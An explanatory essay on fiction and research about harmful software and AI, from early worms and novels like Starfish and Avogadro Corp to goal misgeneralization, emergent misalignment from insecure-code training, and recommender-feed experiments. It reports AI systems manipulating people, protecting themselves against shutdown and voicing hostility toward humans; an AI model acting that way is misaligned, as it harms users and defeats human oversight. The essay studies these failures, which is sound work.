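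Replacing a lost segment is a sensible rule, but a worm whose new segments always crash will never stop replacing them. A worm could also grow when nothing was wrong with its code. If somebody unplugged the link between two segments, each replaced the other with a new segment, so there were two worms when the link came back. This is a small, clear case of harm without intention or understanding, yet Shoch and Hupp wrote that the hidden segments were "desperately trying to replicate". Novelists will find it hard to avoid such language when even the two engineers who wrote the program used it.

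On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the internet that did far more harm than he intended. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to demonstrate weak security without slowing the computers down or attracting attention. The program therefore checked whether each computer already had a copy. Since an administrator could block it by making a computer falsely report that it did, Morris had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven.

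Morris underestimated how often the worm would revisit infected computers. After seven visits, a computer had about a two in three chance of having at least one extra copy (1 − (6/7)^7), and the extra copies piled up until machines ground to a halt. A friend helped Morris send out instructions for killing the worm, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that they arrived too late. A popular estimate, which seems to have started as a guess at MIT, is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. The court ruled that a conviction required intent to break in but not intent to cause damage, so Morris's mistake was no defence.

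Reporters called Brunner, who said in the Los Angeles Times' *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?* that he hoped the worm would be "an awful warning" to people who thought they could run a modern society on secret, computerised information. That is the moral of his novel, but Morris's worm is a better warning about what happens when someone gets a copying rule slightly wrong and has no reliable way to stop the program.

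### A program that grows up

Shoch and Hupp also recommended Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977). In the novel, Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes a program to break into computers. It follows telephone links from one machine to the next, records which methods failed, and passes what it has learned to each new copy. After the university expels him, he improves the program on rented computers and instructs it to avoid detection. When it starts to spread widely, he sends a command to kill it, gets no answer, and assumes it is gone.

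Three years later P-1 contacts him. His instructions to acquire more memory and avoid discovery have worked like hunger and fear, and with thousands of computers to think on, the program has become a person. It reads, jokes and makes plans, and it is willing to kill to protect itself.

The first few chapters of Ryan's novel resemble the story of the Xerox worm, in which a program has a bad copying rule and its author has lost track of it. P-1's two drives are to find machines and to keep running, and the simplest of the real worms did only those two things. Shoch and Hupp let one worm run for over a month, and it developed no personality. P-1 has one because Ryan needed somebody for Burgess to talk to. Once P-1 can talk, the answer to the replacement question also changes, because a different program might have grown up kinder.

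### Gels that learn the wrong lesson

Peter Watts, a Canadian novelist and trained marine biologist, kept his machines mindless for longer. In *Starfish* (1999), a power company staffs a station on the Pacific floor with psychologically damaged people because it expects them to cope better with the strain. Much of the world's equipment runs on "smart gels", slabs of cultured brain cells that learn a job from experience. In his notes to the novel, reproduced in Tablo's *Starfish*, Watts traces the gels to the work of a Japanese scientist who had joined a few neurons into something like simple logic gates.

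The book illustrates the danger with an anecdote about a gel that successfully ran the ventilation at an underground railway station. The gel had learned to turn on the fans according to a clock on the wall, because trains arrived at predictable times, but everyone assumed it was responding to body heat or stale air. When vandals smashed the clock, the fans stayed off and people suffocated.

The main plot repeats this on a larger scale. The workers at the station carry an ancient microbe, βehemoth, which would destroy the rest of life if it spread on land. The officials give a gel the decision about how much to sacrifice to contain it, including whether to set off a nuclear bomb on the sea floor and cause a devastating earthquake.

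The sequel, *Maelstrom* (2001), explains why they did and what went wrong. In its opening scene, reprinted on Worlds Without End's *Maelstrom*, the official Patricia Rowan reflects that nobody would trust another human to choose which cities should burn, since every human is biased. Nobody had considered that gels might be biased too. According to TV Tropes' *Rifters Trilogy*, a fan-written guide, the officials picked a gel from the network at random and refused to tell its programmers why they wanted it.

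The gel previously protected files from "wildlife", the self-evolving programs that have overrun the internet. Because files are simpler than wildlife, the gel learned to favour simple things over complex ones. That rule worked for guarding files, but in its new job the gel had to choose between a microbe and the whole living world, and the same rule led it to favour the microbe.

Rowan and her colleagues unplug it, believing they are in time to stop the microbe, and then people set off the bomb. The earthquake and the wave that follows kill millions. Humans who understood what they were doing therefore caused the worst disaster up to that point, a detail that summaries of the books as a warning about AI tend to leave out.

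Ansible's review of *Starfish* found the gels hard to believe. It compared their hidden flaw to those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which somebody discovers too late that a law against injuring humans never defined "injure". The comparison isn't quite fair, because Asimov's characters can improve the wording of a law, but nobody told the gels to prefer simplicity, so there is no wording to improve. It is harder to believe that a preference for simple files would carry over so conveniently to living things.

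### Learning a goal that only looks right

Researchers call the gel's failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that gives the right answers in training but wrong ones elsewhere. Unlike specification gaming, it can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers wanted.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right earned identical scores, and no test on those levels could have distinguished the two goals. When the researchers moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it had learned the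 wrong goal.

The lesson about the coin stayed within one game, while Watts's gel applied a lesson about files to biology. A more recent experiment suggests that a language model can also carry a lesson over to unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did.

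When the researchers changed the examples so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The code was the same, so the model must also have been learning from the situation.

This case matches *Starfish* less closely than the coin example does, because the training examples were bad to begin with, whereas the gel had been good at guarding files. But it makes the leap from files to microbes look less silly than it did in 1999. It also bears on the dispute about villains, because narrow training on code made the model talk like a film villain, and someone who read only its answers would probably look for a motive rather than examine the training data.

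### Messages that survive

At the start of *Maelstrom*, Rowan correctly suspects that the danger isn't over. Before the officials unplugged the gel, it had passed its preference on to other parts of the network. One result was a hijacked airship, which was two hours from releasing infected people into the general population. Elias Murphy, who works with the gels, tells Rowan that the pattern is now "just a junk meme" and will die out within a week or two unless something reinforces it. He says the gels aren't plotting anything and are "just manipulating variables."

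Lenie Clarke, a worker from the undersea station, survives the bomb and walks ashore carrying the microbe. Refugees begin to tell stories about her. Her name turns out to be the reinforcement, because programs in the network's wildlife that happen to carry it get copied more often than others, and their descendants carry it too. Eventually the wildlife spreads her legend and helps her, although none of it knows who she is.

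Programs can spread this way without intelligence, given copying and enough time. If one program in a million mentions Clarke and leaves 10% more copies per generation than its competitors, its kind will match the rest in number after about 145 generations, because 1.1^145 is roughly a million. At one second per generation, that takes less than two and a half minutes. Christiano's argument about influence-seeking patterns uses similar logic.

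Removing any one of these programs would achieve nothing, because the others carry the same message, so the wildlife in *Maelstrom* is perhaps the purest example of a diffuse failure in these novels. The publisher evidently didn't think a diffuse failure would sell the book, since the blurb instead has "something vast and inhuman" that "reaches out" to a woman with empty white eyes.

Clarke has a very strong motive for what she does with the network's help, though the network has none for helping her. She becomes a symbol unwittingly, as the Publishers Weekly review of *Maelstrom* says, but according to TV Tropes she spreads the microbe on purpose for much of the book, in revenge on the employer that tried to kill her.

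### A dead man's script

Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006) takes its title from the word for a program that waits in the background until something triggers it. The novel opens with a news report that Matthew Sobol, a rich designer of online games, has died of brain cancer at 34. A program he left behind has been monitoring the news for reports of his death. The report triggers it, and two programmers from his company die in traps he had prepared.

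From then on, news events trigger much of what the Daemon does. It scans reports for words Sobol chose and follows the branch he wrote for that event, much as a computer-controlled character in a game responds when a player opens a door. It can also hold a limited conversation by playing his recorded voice and asking for a yes or a no.

A script like this with 20 yes-or-no forks has more than a million possible paths (2^20), too many for Sobol to have written them all. Game designers solve this problem by steering players back to the same few scenes, and Sobol does it with threats and rewards. The Daemon breaks into companies' networks and destroys the data of those that resist. It also recruits discontented people through his games, paying them and promoting them as if they were still playing. These recruits can understand and handle whatever Sobol didn't foresee, so the software doesn't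 have to.

Suarez is careful not to give the Daemon a mind, yet *Daemon* is as centred on one man as any villain story. Sobol dies before the story starts, so nobody can arrest him or bargain with him, and killing one copy of his program would leave the rest. He is still responsible, because without him there would have been no murders and no plan. In the sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), the recruits start to build what looks like a fairer society, and the worst villains are the people who fight it on behalf of big companies. By then Sobol seems closer to Haflinger, who also wrote an unstoppable program that readers are supposed to welcome.

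### An email optimizer with a deadline

In William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011), David Ryan runs a project at a large internet company to build ELOPe, a program that rewrites emails so that the recipient is more likely to agree. ELOPe uses too much computing power, so the company may cancel it. To save it, Ryan secretly adds an instruction that makes ELOPe reword emails in favour of its own project.

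The project soon gets more servers and programmers, and the team is delighted. ELOPe can bring this about without knowing what a server is, because it only has to find the words that will make a particular manager say yes. Each manager sees a reasonable request from a colleague. Before long ELOPe is redirecting the company's money, moving inconvenient people to other jobs and arranging armed protection for its computers.

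Ryan more or less ordered ELOPe to protect itself, so although its behaviour looks like instrumental convergence, as Skynet's does, the novel is weak evidence that an email program would start protecting itself without being told to. Hertling's portrayal of the office is more convincing. Ryan isn't malicious, and another engineer with his deadline and access might well have done the same, much like the engineers at Uber who switched off an emergency brake.

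The early chapters have aged well, since people now routinely let AI write their emails. The later ones become a fight against an opponent that anticipates its creators' actions. In the next book, *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), ELOPe is a full character that talks to humans, and Hertling starts again with a virus that evolves into a population of new minds.

### Faces for systems

Brunner and Suarez can leave their programs mindless because human characters wrote them to carry out human goals. Ryan and Hertling start with programs that merely follow instructions, but both programs end up thinking, which makes a novel-length chase more exciting. Watts is the exception, though he still surrounds his gels and wildlife with people who have grudges. In later books he adds Achilles Desjardins, a sadist who starts killing after a virus removes his ability to feel guilt.

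In *Red Team Blues*, a post about Cory Doctorow's novel of that name, Watts wrote that Doctorow's villains are really systems that wear "punchable Human faces". Rowan is such a face in *Maelstrom*. Murphy can hate her in a way he can't hate a slab of brain cells, and he has some reason to, since she set off the bomb.

The face doesn't hide the system here, because Watts has the two of them discuss how to repair it. Murphy says his team can find the corrupted gels through "simple interrogation" and replace them with fresh ones. He admits they can do this only "now that we know what to look for", so they couldn't have screened the first gel this way before putting it in charge of a bomb.

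## Recommender algorithms played as characters

Watts gave readers a human official to hate instead of the software. Some stories about social media cast an actor as the software, a recommender algorithm that picks the posts, videos or products each user sees. The algorithm's core calculation is a sum that anyone can do on paper.

### How a feed ranks posts

In March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of the code behind its main feed. Arvind Narayanan explained the central formula in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* For each post a user might see, models trained on past behaviour predict how likely that user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Posts with higher totals go nearer the top.

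Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights, which included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose the program has to rank two posts using only likes and replies.

- The first is a photograph of a friend's new kitchen, with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. It scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185.
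- The second is a sneer at people who vote for the other party, with a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. It scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.695.

The sneer scores nearly four times as much, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. The formula has no term for anger, and a recipe that left people with questions would score the same if its percentages were the same. Posts that make people angry tend to rise because angry people reply, even though no one in this process wants anger. When Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in early 2023, 62% of the political posts in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

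People choose a recommender algorithm's weights and change them often. In the first table of weights that Twitter published, a reply was worth 27 reposts, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's CSMaP. Somebody at the company halved the figure soon afterwards.

X has since published newer versions, and the one released on 13 August 2026 included working weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. The weight for reporting multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny, not the number of reports the post has received. The developers added a note to correct people online who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

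On the August weights, the kitchen scores 0.10 and the sneer 0.27. If the sneer also has a 0.5% chance of making the user press "not interested", its score drops by 0.216 to 0.054, below the kitchen. So a change of a fraction of a percentage point in one prediction can reverse the order. Mick, a user who reads every release, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December a like was worth 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that outsiders can't check whether X runs the code it publishes.

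### Three men in a control room

Jeff Orlowski's Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020) alternates between interviews with former technology insiders and a drama about a teenager called Ben. Vincent Kartheiser plays three parts of a social network's software, named Engagement, Growth and Advertising, who stand around a life-size model of Ben and decide what his phone will show him. When Ben tries to go a week without his phone, they lure him back with news that his ex-girlfriend is seeing someone else. They auction his attention to advertisers. They keep sending him videos from a political movement called the Extreme Center, until he goes to one of its rallies and the police arrest him. Near the end, one of the three asks the others whether they ever wonder if the feed is good for Ben, and they say they don't.

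In Filmmaker Magazine's *Human Experience is the New Fossil Fuel*, Orlowski said the idea of having actors play the algorithm in *The Social Dilemma* took shape after the film-makers had spoken to all the experts, and that they weren't sure it would work until they had finished the film. His earlier documentaries, *Chasing Ice* and *Chasing Coral*, used time-lapse photography to show glaciers retreating and reefs dying. A camera can't record an algorithm's predictions, so this time he had to invent the pictures.

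In October 2020, Facebook published a seven-point reply to the film, *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong*. The company accused the film-makers of giving a "distorted view" to create "a convenient scapegoat" for complex social problems, as ThePrint reported. It said that it gave its News Feed teams no incentive to increase the time people spent on its products, and cited as evidence a 2018 ranking change that had cut use by 50 million hours a day. Facebook then had about 1.4 billion daily users, so the cut was roughly two minutes a day per user.

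The 2018 change is an awkward example for Facebook to cite, because it also gave more weight to comments and reshares. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents in which staff warned that the change was rewarding outrage. The Washington Post reported from the same documents that in 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The following year the company cut the angry face's weight to zero, and people kept using the site as much as before.

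Somebody at Facebook picked the number five, other people discovered its effects, and managers took a long time to act, though presumably nobody there had set out to make people angry. These events would make a good drama without any talking software, and Aaron Sorkin made Haugen's leak the subject of *The Social Reckoning* (2026).

Scholars had a different complaint about *The Social Dilemma*. The Santa Clara University ethics blog post *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity* points out that the experts in the film admit to being addicted themselves, while the three AI "guys" are not. It also quotes a journalist who asked Tristan Harris, a former Google designer and the film's main witness, why the film shows three guys standing there if there is "no cabal". Harris said he saw the point, but that he was a subject of the film and hadn't directed it.

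The historian Lee Vinsel counted the film as "criti-hype", his word for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but treats them as cause for alarm. Social networks tell advertisers that they can steer people's behaviour, and the film repeats that claim by showing Kartheiser's three characters steering Ben with no trouble.

### What an actor can and can't show

The control room shows viewers within a minute or so that the system has commercial targets and that Ben's welfare isn't one of them. I doubt a diagram of the formula would get this across to as many people.

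It also conveys that companies experiment on users without their consent. For a week in 2012, Facebook ran an experiment involving 689,003 people, hiding some cheerful posts from one group and some gloomy posts from another. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts then used fewer positive words in their own, by about one word in a thousand. The effect was tiny, but many people were furious when they learned of the study two years later. Watching three men try things out on a boy who can't see them makes it easy to understand why.

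The portrayal becomes misleading when the three men plot. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's ranking model scores each post independently of the other candidates. The model has no plan for what Ben should watch next month, although some companies do train recommenders to increase use over a longer period, which is a little closer to planning. Even without a plan, a feed can lead Ben to the rally. He replies to one angry video, which raises the predicted chance that he will reply to similar ones, so more of them appear and he replies to some of those. This is more worrying than the story Orlowski filmed because there is no plotter who could have a change of heart.

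The three men also know Ben far too well, understanding that he is heartbroken and what will hurt him. A ranking model has numbers summarising his past behaviour, and if it correctly gives a post a 5% chance of a reply, he will not reply to about 19 in 20 such posts. These predictions are worth a lot of money across billions of posts, but making them is not the same as understanding one boy. Musk himself called X's algorithm "dumb" when the company published a new version in January 2026, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. In *QualityLand*, Kling makes better use of a profile that is wrong about its customer.

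Splitting the software into three characters suggests that a company has several goals, but one actor plays all three, and together they run everything. On X, by contrast, separate programs collect posts, score them, hide those that break rules, and move posts around so that advertisements don't appear next to something unpleasant.

More importantly, the control room leaves out the people who write the posts. Mick reads X's code with Claude's help and tells other users which kinds of post now earn points. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies. According to its code, the penalty is that the ranking stops counting the replies it predicts for those posts. Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched the penalty on, but was already advising people how to avoid it. Posters adapt to the weights, and X changes the weights in response. Removing one of these people or changing one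 weight wouldn't end that cycle.

Experts, like film-makers, talk about recommender algorithms as if they had motives. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), one says that Musk's AI "has learned that anger keeps people on the platform". More exactly, the model has learned which posts people respond to, and many of those posts make them angry. It is unsurprising that people see a motive here, since Heider and Simmel's students saw a bully in a cardboard triangle. The expert's wording does little harm in everyday use, but it would mislead anyone repairing the system, who would search the code for an instruction to promote anger and find a weight on replies instead.

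Another way to explain a ranking formula is to let people change it. In September 2026, Renée DiResta, one of the experts in the Netflix film *The Social Dilemma*, and the researcher Jonathan Stray introduced a tool called MySky. It will reach far fewer people than the film did, but according to DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, anyone with an account on the social network Bluesky can use it to inspect and change their own feed.

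### A restaurant app and a pony game

In the television series *Mrs. Davis* (2023), by Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof, nearly everyone in the world consults an algorithm through an earpiece, and many people worship it. The algorithm sends users on quests and rewards them with virtual wings. Simone, a nun who hates it, agrees to find the Holy Grail because it promises to shut itself down if she succeeds.

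Late in the series, Simone meets the programmer who wrote the algorithm. The programmer had designed it as an app for Buffalo Wild Wings, a chain of chicken restaurants, which turned it down. She released it anyway, with traces of the original brief still in the code. The wings were originally chicken wings, and the Grail comes from a corporate slogan that called complete customer satisfaction the company's holy grail.

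This joke describes specification gaming quite exactly. The program applies a phrase from a marketing document in a setting where it means something else, much as Watts's gel applied a lesson about files to living things. It also flatters its users, because they engage more when they hear what they want to hear. Hernandez and Lindelof have it speak through whoever is wearing an earpiece instead of giving it a face, so its voice changes from scene to scene. This suits personalised software better than three men at a console. But the program is still a single character that bargains with the heroine, and the problem ends when it shuts down.

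"Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), an online story by an author called Iceman, also begins with a commercial contract. The toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on *My Little Pony*. Hanna, who runs the studio, builds an AI to play the ruling princess and gives it the goal of satisfying human values "through friendship and ponies", a phrase she includes because of the licence. She goes ahead because she believes that somebody will soon build an AI this powerful, possibly for an army, and that hers will be kinder.

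The AI, CelestAI, studies each player and builds a private world full of companions designed for that person. It's a recommender that doesn't need a catalogue, because it can make whatever would suit the user best. Before long it offers to move people's minds into the game permanently, using a scan that destroys the brain. Hanna's rules forbid it to do this without consent, so it gets consent by telling each person what they want to hear. As more people leave, the world outside gets lonelier and poorer, which makes the offer more attractive to everyone who remains. Eventually it turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into hardware for running the game.

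CelestAI keeps every rule and, by its own measure, never fails a user. The people in the game are happy, and readers still argue about whether the ending is a horror story. CelestAI's appearance matters to the plot because players trust a gentle princess more than they would trust a dialogue box. In Iceman's story the software presents itself to users as a character, whereas Orlowski personified the software himself. On the replacement question, removing CelestAI would prevent the pony world, but if Hanna is right about her competitors, another AI would have remade the universe to serve a different goal.

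### Sorting by controversy

Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down, lets readers sort posts by how controversial they are. In the code it once published, a post's controversy score is its total number of votes raised to the power of the smaller side of the vote divided by the larger. A small, evenly split vote can therefore score much higher than a large, nearly unanimous one. A post with 1,000 votes in favour and 10 against scores 1,010 to the power of 0.01, or about 1.07, while a post with 100 votes on each side scores 200 to the power of 1, which is 200.

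Scott Alexander's short story "Sort by Controversial" (2018) is about a program that learns to write divisive statements. The narrator works for a small advertising company, where a colleague trains a program on Reddit posts to write new ones that will be popular. They then train it on controversial posts, and it produces what the story calls scissor statements, which seem obviously true to some people and obviously, offensively false to others. Each side concludes that the other must be lying or wicked. The first statement the staff try is about a technical programming question, and they argue over it so bitterly that the company collapses. Later the narrator recognises real political controversies among the statements the program had generated.

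Alexander gives the program no dialogue or desires. It does what a sorting button does, only much better, and the hatred comes entirely from the readers. Everyone who reads a scissor statement immediately sees some of their colleagues as villains. Nobody has shown that software can write such statements on demand, and the story would be less frightening if the effect were as small as those researchers have measured on real feeds. But the story works without a villain controlling the program, and people still use "scissor statement" for a certain kind of public argument.

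Jesse Armstrong's film *Mountainhead* (2025) also keeps the software offstage. Four technology tycoons spend a weekend in a mountain house while fake videos, made with new tools on a platform that one of them owns, set off massacres around the world. The owner doesn't want the massacres, but he won't withdraw the tools. A friend of his owns software that could identify the fakes. When the friend objects to how the others are behaving, they try to murder him. Armstrong represents the harm through the man who could switch the tools off, which answers the complaint that stories about algorithms leave out their owners.

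### Replacing the algorithm in real feeds

The replacement question is a thought experiment in fiction, but researchers can test it on feeds by replacing the algorithm for some users and not others.

Researchers made the largest early attempts on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, in cooperation with the platforms' owner, Meta, and published the first results in 2023. They gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party didn't detectably change. Neither removing reshared posts nor showing fewer posts from like-minded sources made a detectable difference to polarization.

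Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest why switching an algorithm off might do so little. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users of X to spend seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, and 4,965 completed the study. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on shifted their policy priorities 0.11 standard deviations in a conservative direction and made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching it off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Neither switch significantly affected how people felt about the two parties.

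A third approach is to keep a ranked feed but change which posts rank highest. Piccardi and colleagues tested this on 1,256 users of X for ten days in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). They didn't need the company's permission because a browser extension rearranged the posts as they arrived. People who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The change was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Likes and reposts didn't change significantly.

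In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a bigger and longer test. For six months around the 2024 election, they gave 9,386 people either the usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives. One alternative, for example, ranked compassionate or thoughtful posts higher and insulting ones lower, and another added news from reliable sources. Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth.

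People with the new feeds spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook but 19 seconds more on X. So X's usual ranking, despite its weights on engagement, wasn't maximizing the time these people spent there. Users reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or on support for political violence.

Most of the hostility stayed when the algorithm changed. If the feed were a villain like the three men in *The Social Dilemma*, replacing it should have removed much more. But the experiments may understate the effect of changing everyone's feed. The browser extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Everyone outside the experiment also kept their old feed, so politicians and journalists still had the same reasons to write posts that start fights. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based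 Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on the rankings themselves, in which rewarding engagement and personalizing the results together made audiences more polarized.

An average can also hide somebody like Ben. On a platform with a billion users, one user in a thousand is a million people. If that many became fanatics and each moved 50 points on the scale, the average would move by 0.05 points, which none of these studies could have detected.

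## How often screen fiction makes AI the villain

Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* (2025), the largest count of screen AIs, found that about half were humanity's foes and that this share has stayed roughly the same for seventy years. A data analyst trained a model to identify films with an AI character from more than 24,000 Wikipedia summaries and classify that character as friend or foe. The result only partly supports critics of villain stories, who assume that film studios favour hostile machines.

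AI characters have become more common, with jumps in the 1980s and the 2010s, and nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade have one. If half of those films have a villainous AI, someone who watches 40 mainstream films a year will see about three of them. Audiences now see more villainous AIs and more friendly robots than they used to.

The share of AI villains may have changed more than the results suggest. Stat Significant doesn't report how often the model agreed with human readers, and the model's mistakes would pull the measured share towards half. If the model judged 80% of films correctly, a real rise from 30% villains to 70% would look like a rise from 38% to 62%. A share of half also doesn't by itself show whether studios favour AI villains. A fair test would compare AIs with other powerful characters, such as aliens, police chiefs and company directors.

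Smaller counts are also fairly even. *Robots in movies* (2024) examined 34 popular films and franchises and found that their robots tend to be either very sociable or violent, with sociable ones slightly more common. For *Untold AI* (2018), Christopher Noessel, a designer who writes about science fiction interfaces, scored 120 films and series from −2 (very negative about AI) to 2 (very positive). The average was just below zero.

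*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) reports a much gloomier figure. In decisions collected from 824 films, series, novels and science books, fictional machines did what people would have wanted only 21.2% of the time. But the decisions were generated by a language model from its training, and people labelled the answers to only 51 questions. The model's descriptions were also unreliable. One said Skynet launched its missiles to preserve life on the planet, when in the films Skynet is protecting itself.

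### Gunfights and institutions

Counting AIs as friends or foes doesn't show how the harm comes about. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, came closer to explaining this by analysing the language of 565 pages of plot synopses, covering 113 films. Their software grouped passages that used similar words, and they named each of the six groups it found. The largest, "antagonist", contained 27% of the text that the software could classify. The smallest, "institution", contained 8%.

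These are shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more. The software left 27% of the text unclassified, so the antagonist group makes up about a fifth of all the text.

The groups don't separate stories with a villain from stories without one, either. The antagonist group's typical words include "door", "shoot", "gun" and "truck", so it mostly picks out chases and gunfights, many of them from the *Terminator* films. The institution group's typical words include "president", "government" and "military". Its films include *2001* and *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which a defence computer takes control of the world's nuclear weapons. HAL and Colossus are among the most famous hostile machines in cinema, but the vocabulary around them put both in the institution group.

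When Peiro and colleagues mapped the groups, a contrast they interpreted as individuals versus systems explained 32% of the variation, and the contrast between good and bad for humanity explained 26%. A friend-or-foe count measures only the second, smaller contrast.

### Stories that nobody films

Noessel wanted to know which stories people should be telling about AI but aren't. He began the work with eight other people at a workshop in Norway, then continued alone.

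1. He listed films and series from *Metropolis* (1927) onwards, using the workshop's suggestions, a Wikipedia list and a few additions from the film database IMDb. American companies had at least a share in 103 of the 120.
2. He asked what each one implied that people should expect from AI, and ended up with 35 lessons. A film could have several.
3. He read manifestos about AI, such as open letters and statements of principle, and boiled them down to a single list of recommendations.
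4. He matched the lessons to the recommendations and looked at what was left over.

Noessel first found 22 recommendations with a counterpart on screen and 27 without. After he added more manifestos, including Google's AI principles, the number without a counterpart rose to 29. The table gives his original list, shortened and with some items merged.

| Aim | Recommendations with no counterpart on screen |
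|---|---|
| Build the right AI | Make it secure and reliable; have it explain its reasoning and state how confident it is; let people object to its decisions and ask for a human review; give it a human-like ability to learn; build superintelligences that balance each other |
| Build it in the right way | Fund research and cooperate on it; make better design tools; debate machine ethics; involve a wider range of people; avoid stifling innovation; give AI a suitably precise model of the world |
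| Manage the risks | Find ways to evaluate them; deal with the disruption of jobs; share the benefits fairly; write good liability, humanitarian and criminal law |
| Monitor AI | Find new measures of its abilities and effects |
| Give the public an accurate picture | Avoid hype; teach people, especially legislators, about AI; bring researchers and legislators together |

Several of these would help against diffuse failure. A right to human review might have saved Dickson's book-club customer, and better measures of AI's effects could reveal a loss of control that happens one decision at a time. Others, such as funding research, were unlikely to attract film audiences. Noessel attributes many of the gaps to design work being slow, repetitive and dull on screen. The lack of stories about monitoring puzzled him at first, since police and courtroom dramas are popular and could easily include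 it. He came to suspect that explaining both an AI and the system that monitors it slows a story down.

His matching depended on one person's judgement, as he admits. For example, he lists superintelligences that balance each other as missing, although AIs that keep each other in check are among his 35 lessons from the screen. His results also depend on which works he included. *Brazil* is largely about people who can't get a decision reviewed, but it isn't on his list, presumably because it has no AI. He left out technology that seemed too mundane to matter, such as the automatic doors in *Star Trek*, though he allowed ordinary software if a story showed it harming society.

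### How common each lesson is

The most common lesson in Noessel's sample was that AI will be a useful servant, and the second was that evil people will use it for evil. "AI will be evil" came seventh of the 35. The lessons closest to diffuse failure ranked much lower. That people will rely on AI too much and lose skills was 19th. The "unreasonable optimizer", which pursues its goal in ways most people would find unreasonable, was 23rd, and an AI that interprets instructions in surprising ways was 26th.

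Noessel concluded that inherently evil AI had never dominated. That is true of his categories, but he split hostile AI among several of them. The category for AI that tries to subjugate humans ranks third, and the one for AI that tries to eliminate them ranks 14th. Most people would call both kinds villains. Noessel himself labels the years from the 1980s to 2005 the era of "plain old evil AI".

He also averaged the critics' ratings for the films and series that taught each lesson. Those in which AI diminishes its users averaged 95%, compared with 64% for those in which it is inherently evil and 60% for those with an unreasonable optimizer. The first figure suggests that AI stories can please critics without a villain, but it rests on few titles and doesn't measure ticket sales.

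### The best match

Noessel then ranked the films and series by how well they fit the researchers' concerns. He added one point for each lesson that matched a recommendation, subtracted five for each myth about AI, and multiplied the total by the critics' rating. A film with eight matches and a 90% rating would score 7.2, or 2.7 if it also contained one myth.

*Person of Interest* (2011–2016) was the clear winner. In this American television series, a programmer named Harold Finch has built a surveillance system called the Machine to predict terrorist attacks. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government ignores, so Finch and a former CIA agent try to prevent them. The Machine gives them only a person's social security number. They don't know whether that person will be the victim or the killer, or how the Machine identified them.

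The early seasons are a good study of delegation, because the government and the heroes both act on the output of a system they can't question, and they do so sensibly, since it keeps being right. Later a second AI, Samaritan, gains access to the government's surveillance data and starts to rearrange society as it sees fit. From then on the series is mainly about a war between a good AI and a bad one, and destroying Samaritan ends most of the harm.

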